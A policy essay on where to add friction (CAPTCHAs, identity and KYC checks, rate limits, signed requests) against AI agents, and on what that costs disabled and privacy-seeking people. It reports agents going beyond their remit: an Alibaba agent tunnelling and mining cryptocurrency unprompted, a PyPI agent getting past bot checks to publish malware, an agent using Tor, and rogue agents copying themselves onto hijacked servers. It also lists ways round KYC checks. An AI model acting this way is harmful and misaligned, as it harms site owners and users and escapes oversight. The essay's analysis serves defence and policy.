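Cryptocurrency offers a way around the banks. Nobody can freeze a Bitcoin account or reverse a payment, so governments mostly apply KYC rules to the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Marino and Juels list several ways past those rules, such as exchanges with lax checks and services that mix many users' coins to hide where they came from. An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency may never need an exchange. Marino and Juels also mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network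 tunnels and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The companies that issue stablecoins, such as the USDC in x402 payments, can block particular addresses, but someone must first identify which ones belong to the agent.

Checks at phone companies would also help protect websites. Many sites already use a phone number as rough evidence that a user is real, so they depend on whoever sold the number. Adler and colleagues note that scammers have obtained numbers through Twilio, a company that sells phone services to programmers. If every seller identified its buyers, each site that asks for a number would be better protected without changing anything or learning the user's name. But one careless seller would undo this if the sites accepted its numbers, as with the email providers at PyPI.

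A KYC check at a cloud company would link a rented server to a customer. This check matters most against a rogue agent trying to set up copies of itself. The agent could avoid it by breaking into someone's server or using one of the open MCP servers that run commands for anyone. Marino and Juels also describe a partnership that lets developers run agents on a decentralised blockchain network, where there may be no single company able to identify the customer or switch the agent off.

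These checks would do little to stop a runaway agent, since its operator has already passed them, but they help afterwards. If a flood of requests comes from a rented server, the victim can report its IP address to the cloud company, which can look up the customer and phone them or shut the server down. How much damage this prevents depends on how quickly the company responds to complaints.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't prevent lending and sale either, because criminals can pay people to open bank accounts in their own names. But these people take a bigger risk than someone who sells an anonymous credential, who may lose access to a few websites. The bank has the account seller's name and address, so the police may come to them first.

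## Who pays for friction?

Identity checks, puzzles and filters apply to everyone who uses a service, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. Many lose only a few seconds, but some can't get through at all.

### CAPTCHAs and screen readers

Blind people usually read the web with a screen reader, a program that turns a page into speech or braille. Developers are supposed to give each image a text description for the screen reader to read, but describing a CAPTCHA image would give any bot the answer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, reviewed the alternatives in a draft note, *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021). It found that puzzles by their nature exclude many disabled people. Spoken letters exclude deaf people, and because software can recognise speech too, designers add noise that makes the letters hard for anyone to follow. People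 who are both deaf and blind can use neither the image nor the audio version. Even simple sums are a barrier for people with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic.

The accessibility organisation WebAIM surveyed 1,539 screen reader users around New Year 2024. According to *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, respondents rated CAPTCHAs the most problematic item on the web by a notable margin, and the ranking has hardly changed in 14 years. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent all screen reader users. The question also described CAPTCHAs as images of text, a type that fewer sites now use.

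Newer CAPTCHAs aren't necessarily more accessible. In September 2025, Luxembourg's government checked 821 public websites and found CAPTCHAs on 101 of them (accessibilite.public.lu, *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility*, 2025). At least 53 used the version of Google's reCAPTCHA that can show picture puzzles. That version is supposed to offer audio too, but W3C found that it sometimes withholds the audio and shows a message that the visitor's network may be sending automated queries. hCaptcha, a bot-protection company, says that audio puzzles discriminate against many disabled users and are easy for software to solve. It leaves each website to decide whether hCaptcha's other accessibility options are good enough.

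### How long people take

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,400 online workers to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. The study is the largest recent measurement of human solving times, but it is now mostly of historical interest.

| CAPTCHA | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 71–85% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% |
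| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% |
| Slider | 28–30 seconds | Not available |
| Rotating or choosing an object | 18–42 seconds | Not available |

For distorted text, the success rate is the share of puzzles on which at least two of three people agreed, and it rises to between 73% and 93% when capitalization is ignored. Solving time rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, which makes a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old. But only 58 participants were 60 or older, and anyone who couldn't solve the puzzles couldn't finish the study.

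People who encounter a CAPTCHA while doing something else may solve it faster. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) timed real users of account services, who took an average of 1.85 seconds on the checkbox and 10.3 seconds on picture challenges. But difficulty varies a lot. In *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025), 23 people had a minute for each attempt at a set of existing CAPTCHAs. Most failed their first attempt, and some needed more than three attempts.

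These differences affect estimates of the total time people spend on CAPTCHAs. In a 2021 post cited in W3C's note, Cloudflare claimed that humanity wastes about 500 years a day on CAPTCHAs, at an average of 32 seconds each. If the true average were 10.3 seconds, the same number of puzzles would take about 160 years a day. Cloudflare was promoting a replacement for CAPTCHAs at the time.

Averages also don't show that some people never get in. Nearly every sighted person can get past a picture puzzle within a few retries, but retries don't help a blind visitor who has no alternative.

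### Why assistive tools look like bots

An invisible CAPTCHA has no puzzle to see or hear, but it may still exclude disabled people because it compares each visitor with a typical one, who moves a mouse. Screen reader users generally navigate by keyboard. The Luxembourg government warns that a detector whose baseline for normal behavior leaves out disabled people may block them or send them to a puzzle they can't solve. W3C reported that keyboard navigation had begun to trigger picture puzzles in reCAPTCHA's checkbox version.

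A bot detector's low overall error rate can hide the fact that it blocks an entire group of users. Suppose 500 of a site's 100,000 daily visitors use screen readers, and the detector flags all of them along with 0.5% of everyone else. It then flags about 1,000 people, or 1% of visitors. A site owner who sees only that 1% won't know that the site has shut out every screen reader user.

AI agents resemble screen readers in more than behaviour, because both can use the labels that developers attach to buttons, links and form fields, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*. An accessible page is therefore also easy for agents to use, whether or not its owner wanted that. Removing the labels to hinder agents would make the page unusable for blind people who rely on screen readers. W3C noticed the same problem with game-based CAPTCHAs, where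 support for screen readers might let bots play too.

Many disabled people also use AI. Of the 1,780 people who answered WebAIM's screen reader survey in July and August 2026, 40.6% said they commonly use it for guidance in online tasks (*Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*). This may often mean asking a chatbot for advice rather than letting AI control the browser. They have good reason to want help, because 95.9% of the million most visited home pages had detectable accessibility failures in 2026 (Gullo, 2026, *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*). The Luxembourg government notes that some blind people already use language models to solve CAPTCHAs, with a high success rate.

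There is little evidence so far on how much blind people would lose if sites shut agents out. In Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), *Are We There Yet?*, eight blind people used an agent for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. GPT-5 carried out 52.5% of them successfully. That is too unreliable to depend on, but GPT-5 is well behind current models, and the study tested desktop applications rather than websites. A11y explained (2026), in *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?*, describes a more encouraging experiment in which 30 blind and low-vision people did better with a conversational browsing system, a research prototype, than with ordinary screen readers. The loss probably grows as agents improve, because a site that blocks a better agent takes more away from its user.

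Web standards don't yet settle whether a site should admit an agent that someone uses as an assistive tool. In October 2026, W3C published a discussion paper that puts accessibility for people first. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026) points out that the discussion paper leaves open how access through an agent should work, including consent and the handover between person and agent.

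### Identity checks as a barrier

Replacing puzzles with identity checks creates other obstacles. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about US government services and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One participant had to leave the login page to fetch a code from her email. When she came back, the page had reset and sent a new code, and the cycle repeated. Another couldn't photograph an identity document well enough for the automatic quality check and lost access to her benefit letters. A third succeeded by steadying the phone and running each photo through text recognition to confirm that he had captured the correct side.

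Such checks can make people less secure. Participants described a government office where the terminals had no braille or tactile markings, so a blind visitor had to dictate their social security number to a companion in a public waiting room. Oommen and Sharma argue that people who can't use the official route usually find a workaround that exposes their data to helpers or bystanders. The sample is too small to show how common this is. The Reddit posts also suggest that sighted people struggle with many of the same login problems.

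Going in person isn't always easier. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration stopped verifying people by phone for many services while closing some of its offices. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person requirement. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

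Some people lack what a check requires. Hundreds of millions have no official identity document. Someone without fingers can't use a fingerprint reader, and W3C notes that sensors often fail on older people's worn fingerprints. *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2022) adds that biometric systems may fail to recognise that a disabled person is present. A code sent only by voice call excludes deaf people, and one sent only by text excludes people without a phone they can read. Even in WebAIM's 2026 survey, whose respondents were mostly confident internet users, about 8% didn't use a screen reader on a mobile device.

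W3C reports that disabled people and the organisations serving them usually strongly oppose the idea of registering for an exemption, because it would create a list of disabled people and stigmatise those on it.

### What sites learn about their visitors

The checks that require the least effort from visitors often collect the most data. According to W3C, the data Google gathered through the reCAPTCHA checkbox included mouse clicks, the browser's language and plugins, and every cookie Google had placed in the previous six months. Google could combine this with what it already knew about a person's searches and location. The newer version only gives the site a score and doesn't itself interrupt visitors, but W3C warns that it also helps Google acquire more data about them.

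A site can also fingerprint its visitors by summarising the technical traits of each connection in a code that helps identify the device. Darous (2026) explains the method in *Prevent web data extraction by blocking access to the website*, written for the laboratory of France's data protection authority. The site compares the code with those of known browsers and looks for contradictions between layers of the connection. Using a VPN is another possible sign of a bot, but a poor one, since many people use VPNs to avoid being tracked. Treating VPN use as a sign of a bot means these people have to give up some privacy to look human.

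People who need anonymity have the most to lose from friction. *TorPolice* (2017) reported that the anonymity network Tor had almost two million daily users, including dissidents, journalists and whistle-blowers. Many services blocked Tor users or made them solve numerous CAPTCHAs because botnets were sending spam and attacks through the same network. More recent detectors can still mistake legitimate users for bots. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) looks for browser traits that shouldn't occur together. Its tests found few false positives among ordinary users, but it identified some privacy tools as a possible source of them.

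Privacy and accessibility can also conflict. W3C found that private browsing or clearing cookies could make reCAPTCHA fall back to a traditional puzzle for many users of assistive technology. A blind person may therefore have to let Google track them to avoid a picture puzzle they can't see.

Proof of work largely avoids this conflict because it requires neither personal data nor a picture, and W3C sees no direct accessibility problem in it. Instead, it burdens people with slow devices. Even a new iPhone would have needed nearly three minutes at the highest Anubis setting described earlier.

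### What sites and customers lose by blocking

Searles and colleagues tried to measure how often CAPTCHAs drive people away. Of 574 people who started a follow-up study, 174 quit before finishing. People who thought they were testing account forms were 120% more likely to quit than people who knew they had come to solve CAPTCHAs. But these were paid workers who faced ten puzzles in a row and could easily switch to other paid jobs. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in one version of the test and raised it by half in the other, so the results are noisy, and a shop can't use them to estimate how many sales it loses to CAPTCHAs.

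Individual site owners report losing visitors. joost.blog's *Block the abuse, not the future* describes a hosting company that put a CAPTCHA on the author's website to keep agents out. Real customers then had to prove they were human before they could read a page. The author argues that serving a stored copy of a page never costs more than turning a customer away. That is convincing for a shop's product page, but less so for search results and other pages that a server has to build for each request, especially if most requests don't come from customers.

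Users lose time when an agent returns a delegated task unfinished. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) says that websites block agents for security, because they mistake them for scrapers, or because they have decided to exclude them. Even partners can block agents by mistake. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that human-verification checks stopped consumer agents on the website of Walmart, a partner. Walmart, Meta, Stripe and others have since begun work on a standard for how agents deal with businesses.

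Deliberate blocks can also make prices harder to compare. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched a shopping tool, Amazon disallowed ChatGPT's agents in its robots.txt file. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* reports that ChatGPT could then no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices or reviews. The block protects Amazon's position as the place where people start shopping, but shoppers have to check its prices themselves.

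Small websites have fewer choices. Marro and colleagues point out that issuing API keys or running an OAuth login takes engineering work, security expertise and maintenance. For many small sites the effort outweighs the benefit, so they either let all automated visitors in or block them all. Researchers then sometimes scrape pages meant for people, which gives them less reliable data and adds traffic to the site.

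Barriers don't affect every scraper equally. Zyte, which sells scraping services, found no detectable barrier on 18.5% of the landing pages it audited and just one on another 30.7%, but it still placed 88% of the sites in the two easiest tiers for its own tools. Zyte has an interest in making scraping look easy, but its business depends on customers who will pay to get past barriers. An archive or a student who can't pay is more likely to give up.

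### What openness costs

Sites pay for the traffic from software they let in. Most operators' figures, like kernel.org's 7 million bot requests a day, count requests to a single site and leave out what the traffic cost. The same number of requests might be trivial for a large shop but take a volunteer project offline.

Galilee and colleagues at Cloudflare say bots' repeat fetches of unchanged pages number in the billions, but they don't give the total number of requests, so readers can't tell what share of traffic is wasted. Cloudflare sells both bot protection and tools for serving agents.

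Shares of automated traffic also need careful reading because they depend on whether requests or pages are counted. Suppose a person opens one page, and their browser makes 50 requests for its text, images and scripts. An agent then fetches the plain text of ten pages with ten requests. The agent made 17% of the requests but fetched 91% of the pages. Neither percentage shows how much the agent cost the site's operator or whether anyone authorised it. Many of the agents that query honeycomb.io, for instance, presumably work for paying customers.

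Publishers can lose income as well as computing power. In a July 2025 message to a W3C mailing list, Wolberger passed on Cloudflare data showing that OpenAI fetched 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site. Cloudflare sells bot protection, and the ratio covers mostly bulk crawling, so it is weak evidence about a personal assistant that reads one article for its user.

*Fighting bots is fighting humans*, a 2024 blog commentary, centers on that distinction. It objects to companies copying articles for training, but suggests that sites let an agent through, as they would a browser, when the agent fetches a page to answer someone's question. It also argues that registration walls and CAPTCHAs make the web worse for everybody. The writer Molly White, quoted in Willison (2024), adds that any limit on bots will let some bots in and keep some people out, so a site can only choose where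 to set the cutoff.

### Who gets to decide?

Often the site doesn't make that choice alone. Searles and colleagues cite a count by the company BuiltWith of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, of which 97.3% used Google's. Sites with CAPTCHAs made up only about 2% of all the sites BuiltWith counted, but CAPTCHAs are far more common on busy sites. Darous cites a BuiltWith figure that nearly a third of the million most visited sites use them. If Google's detector misjudges a group of people, those people may have trouble on a large part of the web.

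The companies that deliver web pages have similar influence. W3C estimated in 2021 that content delivery networks, such as Cloudflare's, carried almost two-thirds of internet content, so the companies running them ended up deciding which visitors are human, though no one planned this.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US organisation that defends civil liberties online, fears that new internet standards will give such gatekeepers even more power. In June 2026, it objected to two projects at the Internet Engineering Task Force (EFF, 2026). The first, AI Preferences, would let publishers state in robots.txt that they don't want AI companies to use their pages, and some countries could make those statements legally binding. The second is Web Bot Auth.

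EFF accepts that AI bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, and that protecting sites from aggressive bots is worthwhile. But it objects that a site that can identify every bot can also block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it. Large AI companies could afford the fee, but many researchers, archivists and startups couldn't. EFF's examples of what might disappear include journalists' investigations, the Internet Archive's copies of old pages, price comparison and accessibility tools.

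Sites can already block visitors by address or client name without signatures, and Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone to keep a list. But signatures would make selective blocking much easier and more accurate. Comet looked like Chrome, and Amazon's first technical block on it lasted no more than a day. If agents had to sign, a shop with its own assistant could reliably exclude rival assistants. EFF's argument therefore applies more to compulsory signing and shared lists than to voluntary signatures. EFF doesn't explain how a small site could stop an aggressive bot that it can't tell from others.

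Site operators who favour signatures see them as a way to block less. A joost.blog post proposes that agents sign their requests and that sites offer them an API or a paid tier and limit each agent's rate, because a signature gives a site more information than a CAPTCHA does. The permissions file that Marro and colleagues propose needs no central company and would let sites concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules. Neither proposal stops a large platform from writing rules that exclude competitors.

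Galilee and colleagues, replying on behalf of the infrastructure companies, argue that site owners should decide whom to welcome. They say that anyone can implement the standards Cloudflare uses, and that owners can choose other providers for identity and payments. They warn against a future in which a few companies control discovery, identity and payments, yet they describe Cloudflare as sitting "in the middle of all of this by design". An open standard lets sites switch providers, but a small site that accepts Cloudflare's default list will still exclude anyone Cloudflare leaves off it.

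The table sets out who bears the cost of each measure, and of having none.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How well anyone has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible CAPTCHA | All visitors, in time; disabled people, who may be shut out | Solving times well, up to 2023; exclusion through volunteer surveys and small studies |
| Invisible scoring and fingerprinting | Users of screen readers, VPNs and Tor; everyone whose data the site collects | The data collected is documented, but wrongful blocks are poorly measured |
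| Rate limit | People who share an address; researchers and archives | Poorly |
| Proof of work | People with slow devices | Solving times on a few devices |
| Charge per request | Agents' users; researchers and archives with little money | Prices are known, lost access isn't |
| Signed requests with an approved list | New agent developers, researchers, archives and rivals of large platforms | Mostly argument and individual disputes |
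| Proof of personhood | People without documents or a suitable device; people unwilling to give biometric data | Estimates of how many lack documents; little on wrongful refusals |
| Know-your-customer check | The same people, and anyone who needs anonymity | Interviews and estimates of travel distance |
| No friction | Site operators and publishers | Counts from single sites, and figures from companies that sell bot protection |

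## Where should friction go, and who would have to apply it?

A service can avoid many of these drawbacks by adding no friction to most of its pages and checking only the few actions that can do serious harm. This is also easier than sorting visitors, because a package registry can always tell whether a request is to read a page or publish a package, but often can't tell whose agent sent it.

NHIMG's *Why do AI-friendly websites still need bot and fraud controls?*, a trade site's advice for security teams, divides websites similarly. Pages that people mostly read can usually stay open, while account creation, login and checkout need stronger defences. Some companies sort by visitor instead. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve agents, on new domains one large network blocks agents by default from any page that carries ads. The owners of those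 pages have a legitimate complaint, because they lose income when agents don't look at ads, but a charge per page would address that loss more directly than a block.

### Which actions deserve a check?

Four questions help to decide how much friction an action needs:

- How much harm can one misuse do?
- Can anyone undo it?
- How many people and authorised agents take this action for good reasons?
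- What substitutes are there? A wrongly refused person loses less if they can go elsewhere, but a refused agent that can go elsewhere hasn't really been stopped.

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the other four.

| Action | Harm from one misuse | Can anyone undo it? | Legitimate users | Substitutes for an unwanted agent | Friction that seems justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
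| Reading a public page | Tiny | Nothing to undo | Nearly everyone | Stored copies | A rate limit |
| Creating an account | Small until the agent uses it | The service can close it | Many | Many for email, few for a particular registry | A light check and low starting limits |
| Publishing code | Can reach every computer that installs it | Only before someone installs it | Few | Few, if the target installs from one registry | A delay or review for new accounts |
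| Moving money | Up to the size of the transfer | Often with cards, rarely with cryptocurrency | Many | Cryptocurrency | Spending limits, and confirmation of large transfers |
| Renting computing power | Can keep a rogue agent running | The provider can shut the server down | Fewer | Other providers, hijacked servers | An identity check |

Reading still needs a rate limit because servers have limited capacity. Cloudflare gives the example of a service built for 100 requests a second that receives 200 and has to drop some, regardless of who sent them.

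Rollbacks can substitute for friction. Chan and colleagues propose them as ways to void or undo what an agent has done. A restaurant that can cancel 40 false bookings within minutes can let agents book freely. Rollbacks are much less useful for software, since 15 computers had already run the malicious package by the time PyPI removed it.

The financial industry is starting to check the agent as well as the customer. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports a warning from Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, that this will be financial firms' next compliance challenge. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a firm should find out, including who operates the agent, how much it may transfer and how someone can revoke its authority. It also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorized to do. An agent may be able to spend everything in its owner's account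 when the owner meant it to spend only $50. If the bank enforced that limit, the agent could not spend more than $50 even if it tried.

### How many people should a service turn away to stop one agent?

In a hypothetical example, a service gets a million sign-ups, of which 100 come from unwanted agents and the rest from people. It adds a check that stops 90% of the agents and 2% of the people. The check stops 90 agents and turns away 19,998 people, or about 222 people for each agent stopped.

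More generally, if a share *a* of sign-ups comes from unwanted agents, and the check stops a share *d* of those agents and a share *f* of people, then the number of people turned away per agent stopped is

*f*(1 − *a*) / (*da*)

The check is worthwhile only if the expected harm from one agent is more than 222 times the harm of turning one person away. The threshold should be slightly higher, because this figure ignores the time lost by people who pass. If each of them spends ten seconds on the check, they lose about 2,700 hours in total, or 30 hours for each agent stopped.

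If a news page earns one cent in advertising from each reader, the check is worthwhile only if an unwanted agent would do more than $2.22 of damage by reading an article. Serving the page costs the publisher a small fraction of a cent, so the check isn't worth having. A crawler that copies the whole archive does more damage, but a rate limit would catch it while affecting far fewer readers.

Suppose turning a programmer away from a software registry costs $20 in lost time. The check is then worthwhile only if unwanted agents would cause more than about $4,440 of damage each, on average. A malicious package could easily do more damage than that, but most unwanted agents won't do any. If one in 50 causes $100,000 of damage and the others cause none, the expected harm is $2,000 per agent, and the check costs more than it saves.

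The same check is worthwhile if the registry applies it at publishing instead of sign-up. Suppose only 50,000 of the million new accounts ever try to publish, including all 100 agents. The check now turns away 998 people, or about 11 per agent stopped, and the threshold drops to about $220. The detector is no more accurate, but the registry no longer applies it to the 950,000 people who never try to publish.

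A registry can lower the threshold further by delaying suspicious accounts instead of refusing them. If a delay of a few hours costs a programmer $1, the threshold is about $11.

The result depends heavily on how common unwanted agents are, which nobody knows for most services. If the million sign-ups included 1,000 of them instead of 100, the original check would turn away only 22 people per agent. A refusal also harms some people more than others. Someone who can't register at one shop can use another, but someone who can't get into a government benefits site may lose their income, so an average cost of $20 per refusal would be badly misleading there.

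### Why services tend to check too little

Even a check that is worthwhile overall may be a bad deal for the service that has to apply it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an email provider would lose $50,000 a year in customers by asking for a phone number, and that this would prevent $200,000 of harm. If only 10% of that harm falls on the provider and its own users, the provider gains $20,000 and loses $50,000, so it won't ask. In general, a service acts on its own if

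*sH* > *C*

where *H* is the harm prevented, *s* is the share of it that the service would have suffered and *C* is the cost of the check. For society as a whole it is enough that *H* > *C*.

Agents that try one provider after another make this worse. If 19 of 20 email providers start asking for a phone number, a persistent agent will eventually try the twentieth, much as the PyPI agent did. The 19 strict providers then get very little protection, and they probably lose customers to the lenient one, because some honest people don't want to give a phone number either.

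Cloud companies have a similar problem. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), a response to a US proposal for customer checks, the technology policy think tank ITIF points out that attackers rent servers as ordinary customers, with stolen cards or through hijacked accounts. These attackers are difficult for any one company to detect and respond to by itself.

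The weakest-provider problem disappears when an agent needs one particular service. The PyPI agent could use any email provider, but it had to publish on PyPI to reach its target, and the agent in AISI's test needed a particular project's maintainers to accept its code. An agent can't avoid a strict check at such a service by switching to a competitor. The service also suffers more of the harm, so it has more reason to add one. This is another argument for checking at the point of publication rather than relying on the email provider.

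### Rules that agents follow voluntarily

The cheapest remedy is for each site to state its rules and hope that agents obey. Marro and colleagues designed agent-permissions.json for this purpose. It is a file at a fixed address on a site, modelled on robots.txt, though a single page can link to a different version with its own rules. A registry's file might contain this:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
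    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#publish", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "human_in_the_loop": true,
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 5, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Open more than one account for the same user." }
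  ]
}
```

Under these rules, an agent may read everything. It may submit the publishing form at most five times an hour, and a person has to confirm each submission. A complete file also includes the version and author, and it can point agents to an API to use instead of the web page.

The software that operates the agent's browser can enforce a resource rule by checking the file before each click and blocking forbidden ones, so enforcement doesn't depend on the language model. An action guideline is written in plain language for the model to take into account, and the model may misread it or reason its way to ignoring it.

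Resource rules could therefore restrain some runaway agents, if the operator's software enforces them and the agent has no other way to send requests. An agent with a command line, like the one at PyPI, could write its own code to send them. Malicious people can switch the check off, and a rogue agent might run on software that never had it. Marro and colleagues accept that their file can't be enforced. They hope the makers of popular agent software will turn the check on by default, so that ignoring the rules takes a deliberate decision.

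The guidelines also create a security risk because a hostile site could use them to slip instructions to an agent. Agent software has to treat them as untrusted, like any other text on a page. Advertising-funded sites have little to gain from the scheme, since even an agent that follows the guidelines costs them income.

Still, a published rule makes blocking fairer. The site can check whether a visitor has just submitted a sixth package within the hour, and no longer has to guess whether the visitor is software or what it intends.

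A rule that nobody enforces may carry little legal weight in the US. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, cites *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision under which liability for unauthorised access depends on whether someone got past a technical barrier, not on whether they broke a written policy. She proposes combining a file of rules with signed identity and a system that checks an agent's identity against the rules. An agent would then have to present a valid credential, forge one or go around the check, and the site would record which it did. But she wrote this in January 2026, before the Ninth Circuit ruled that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. A record of a bypass may be less useful against a developer if the law treats the customer as the one who gained access.

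### Standards and legal duties

Shared standards lower *C*, the cost of a check. For example, a small site could accept another site's PACT token instead of building its own detector. Chan and colleagues also suggest agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from everyone else's, so that a service could slow down agents during a flood of traffic without affecting people. But lenient providers can still decline to adopt a shared standard. Srinivasan adds that if a handful of identity providers decide which agents can use the web, they could become a cartel. She wants simple registration and exemptions for small developers.

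A government could instead require checks at a few services that many agents need. *H* then matters more than *s*, because the service has to comply whether or not it benefits. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed this for companies that rent out computing power, though it focused mainly on who trains the most advanced models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify their customers, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If resellers were exempt, one of them could be the weakest provider.

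The Trump and Biden administrations both proposed this idea, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, is much weaker. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These proposals are meant to keep foreign adversaries away from American chips and servers, so they may miss a rogue agent that rents one cheap machine.

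ITIF's main objection is that the people such rules are meant to catch will lie. This is a good reason not to expect much from a form that asks for a name, but it is a weaker argument against checking documents with the authority that issued them.

Some of the bills introduced in 2026 pull in different directions:

- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI-powered crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026).
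- The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks, as IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports. It puts the work on whoever runs the network and asks nothing of the websites that an agent visits.
- The AI AGENT Act would make large platforms let in authorised agents from other companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that Senator Mark Warner introduced it on the day that OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

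The AI AGENT Act would still let platforms apply some friction. Under the June draft, as Biometric Update describes it, a platform could refuse any agent provider that hadn't registered, repeatedly facilitated fraud or kept acting after a user withdrew consent. The draft would also require NIST, the standards agency, to identify technical standards for agents' access to services, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). A law like this would limit friction against competitors while leaving platforms free to use it against abuse. That seems sensible if regulators can distinguish the two, but Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that platforms will often have both motives for blocking an agent.

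American laws that require friction may also violate the First Amendment. In a law journal article on this kind of regulation, Frischmann and Benesch describe the amendment's protection of speech as a major obstacle to almost any rule about how companies design their services. A duty to check people before they post would probably be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to check people who rent servers.

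### Making operators liable

If operators are liable for whatever their agents do, they have a reason to limit the agents' permissions, watch their runs and give them a way to stop. An operator owes the same damages even if its agent finds a lenient provider. Tech Policy Press argues along these lines that the risk comes from people who give capable systems ever more consequential permissions, and that the systems' autonomy shouldn't obscure who is responsible.

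A victim has to find an agent's operator before suing, so liability depends on some of the identity checks it might seem to replace. Liability gives the operators of runaway agents a strong incentive to prevent damage, but it does nothing about rogue agents, which by definition have nobody to sue. An individual who runs an agent at home may also be unable to pay for the damage.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes closing the gap with a registered legal entity, called an A-corp, behind every agent that takes economically significant actions. The agent would show its A-corp's credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. A business that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent caused. This liability would directly address the problem of the weakest provider by making leniency expensive. The credential wouldn't normally reveal the owner's name to the business, but investigators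 could find it.

The scheme's weakness is that people buying things for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent without an A-corp could claim to be a person. The business would again need a reliable way to recognise software, or have to ask everyone for proof.

### The case against friction

There is plenty of evidence against using friction at all. Capable agents get past it. The agents at PyPI and in AISI's test opened their accounts despite CAPTCHAs and other bot checks, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research finding that such checks don't reliably stop browsing agents. Meanwhile, blind people, people without documents and people who need anonymity get stuck, and they will still get stuck as AI improves and more agents get through.

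The opponent can also argue that friction gives power to the wrong people. Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that platforms block users' agents arbitrarily, which threatens liberty as well as consumer choice. EFF has a similar worry about allowlists.

On this view, effort should go into safer models and better security. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and most of those break-ins relied on weak passwords and similar security flaws. AISI likewise calls standard cyber hygiene the most effective response to what its agents did. Fixing a weak password causes legitimate users almost no inconvenience.

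This argument is convincing about CAPTCHAs on ordinary pages and about priorities for a company that still has weak passwords, but less convincing as a case against all friction. Model safeguards work only when somebody has switched them on, and nobody had in the tests at AISI and Anthropic. A malicious person can also download an open model and remove its filters. Chan and colleagues add that safeguards inside a model don't give the victim anyone to hold responsible afterwards. Security fixes can't cover everything either. PyPI is designed to let strangers publish code, so an agent can publish malware there without exploiting a flaw in the site.

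### The case for friction

Friction can be useful even if it only delays an agent until somebody notices. If a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing an attack in any given hour, a 24-hour delay gives it a 71% chance of noticing in time. With no monitor, the chance is zero however long the delay. At PyPI, the barriers held the agent up for hundreds of actions while nobody was watching, which is good evidence both that barriers delay agents and that the delay can be wasted.

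Barriers also make agents do unusual things to get around them. In AISI's test, the agent used Tor, which set off an alarm. This is the best evidence that friction helps with detection, but it is a single case, and the alarm belonged to the agent's operator.

A service could look for the same kind of signal itself. In the sign-up example, the check refuses 19,998 people and 90 agents. Suppose that 1% of the refused people and half of the refused agents come back through Tor or under a new identity. The service then has about 245 cases, few enough for a small team to review by hand. Agents make up 45 of them, or nearly one in five, compared with one in 10,000 of the original sign-ups. Most of the cases would still be innocent people, including some who use Tor for their own safety, so the service should review the accounts rather than ban them automatically.

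Nobody has published data on how people and agents behave after a refusal. Services could collect it from their own logs, starting with the accounts that later turned out to be malicious. Where a key or signature identifies an agent's operator, services could also send the warning to that operator, who can see the rest of the run and switch the agent off.
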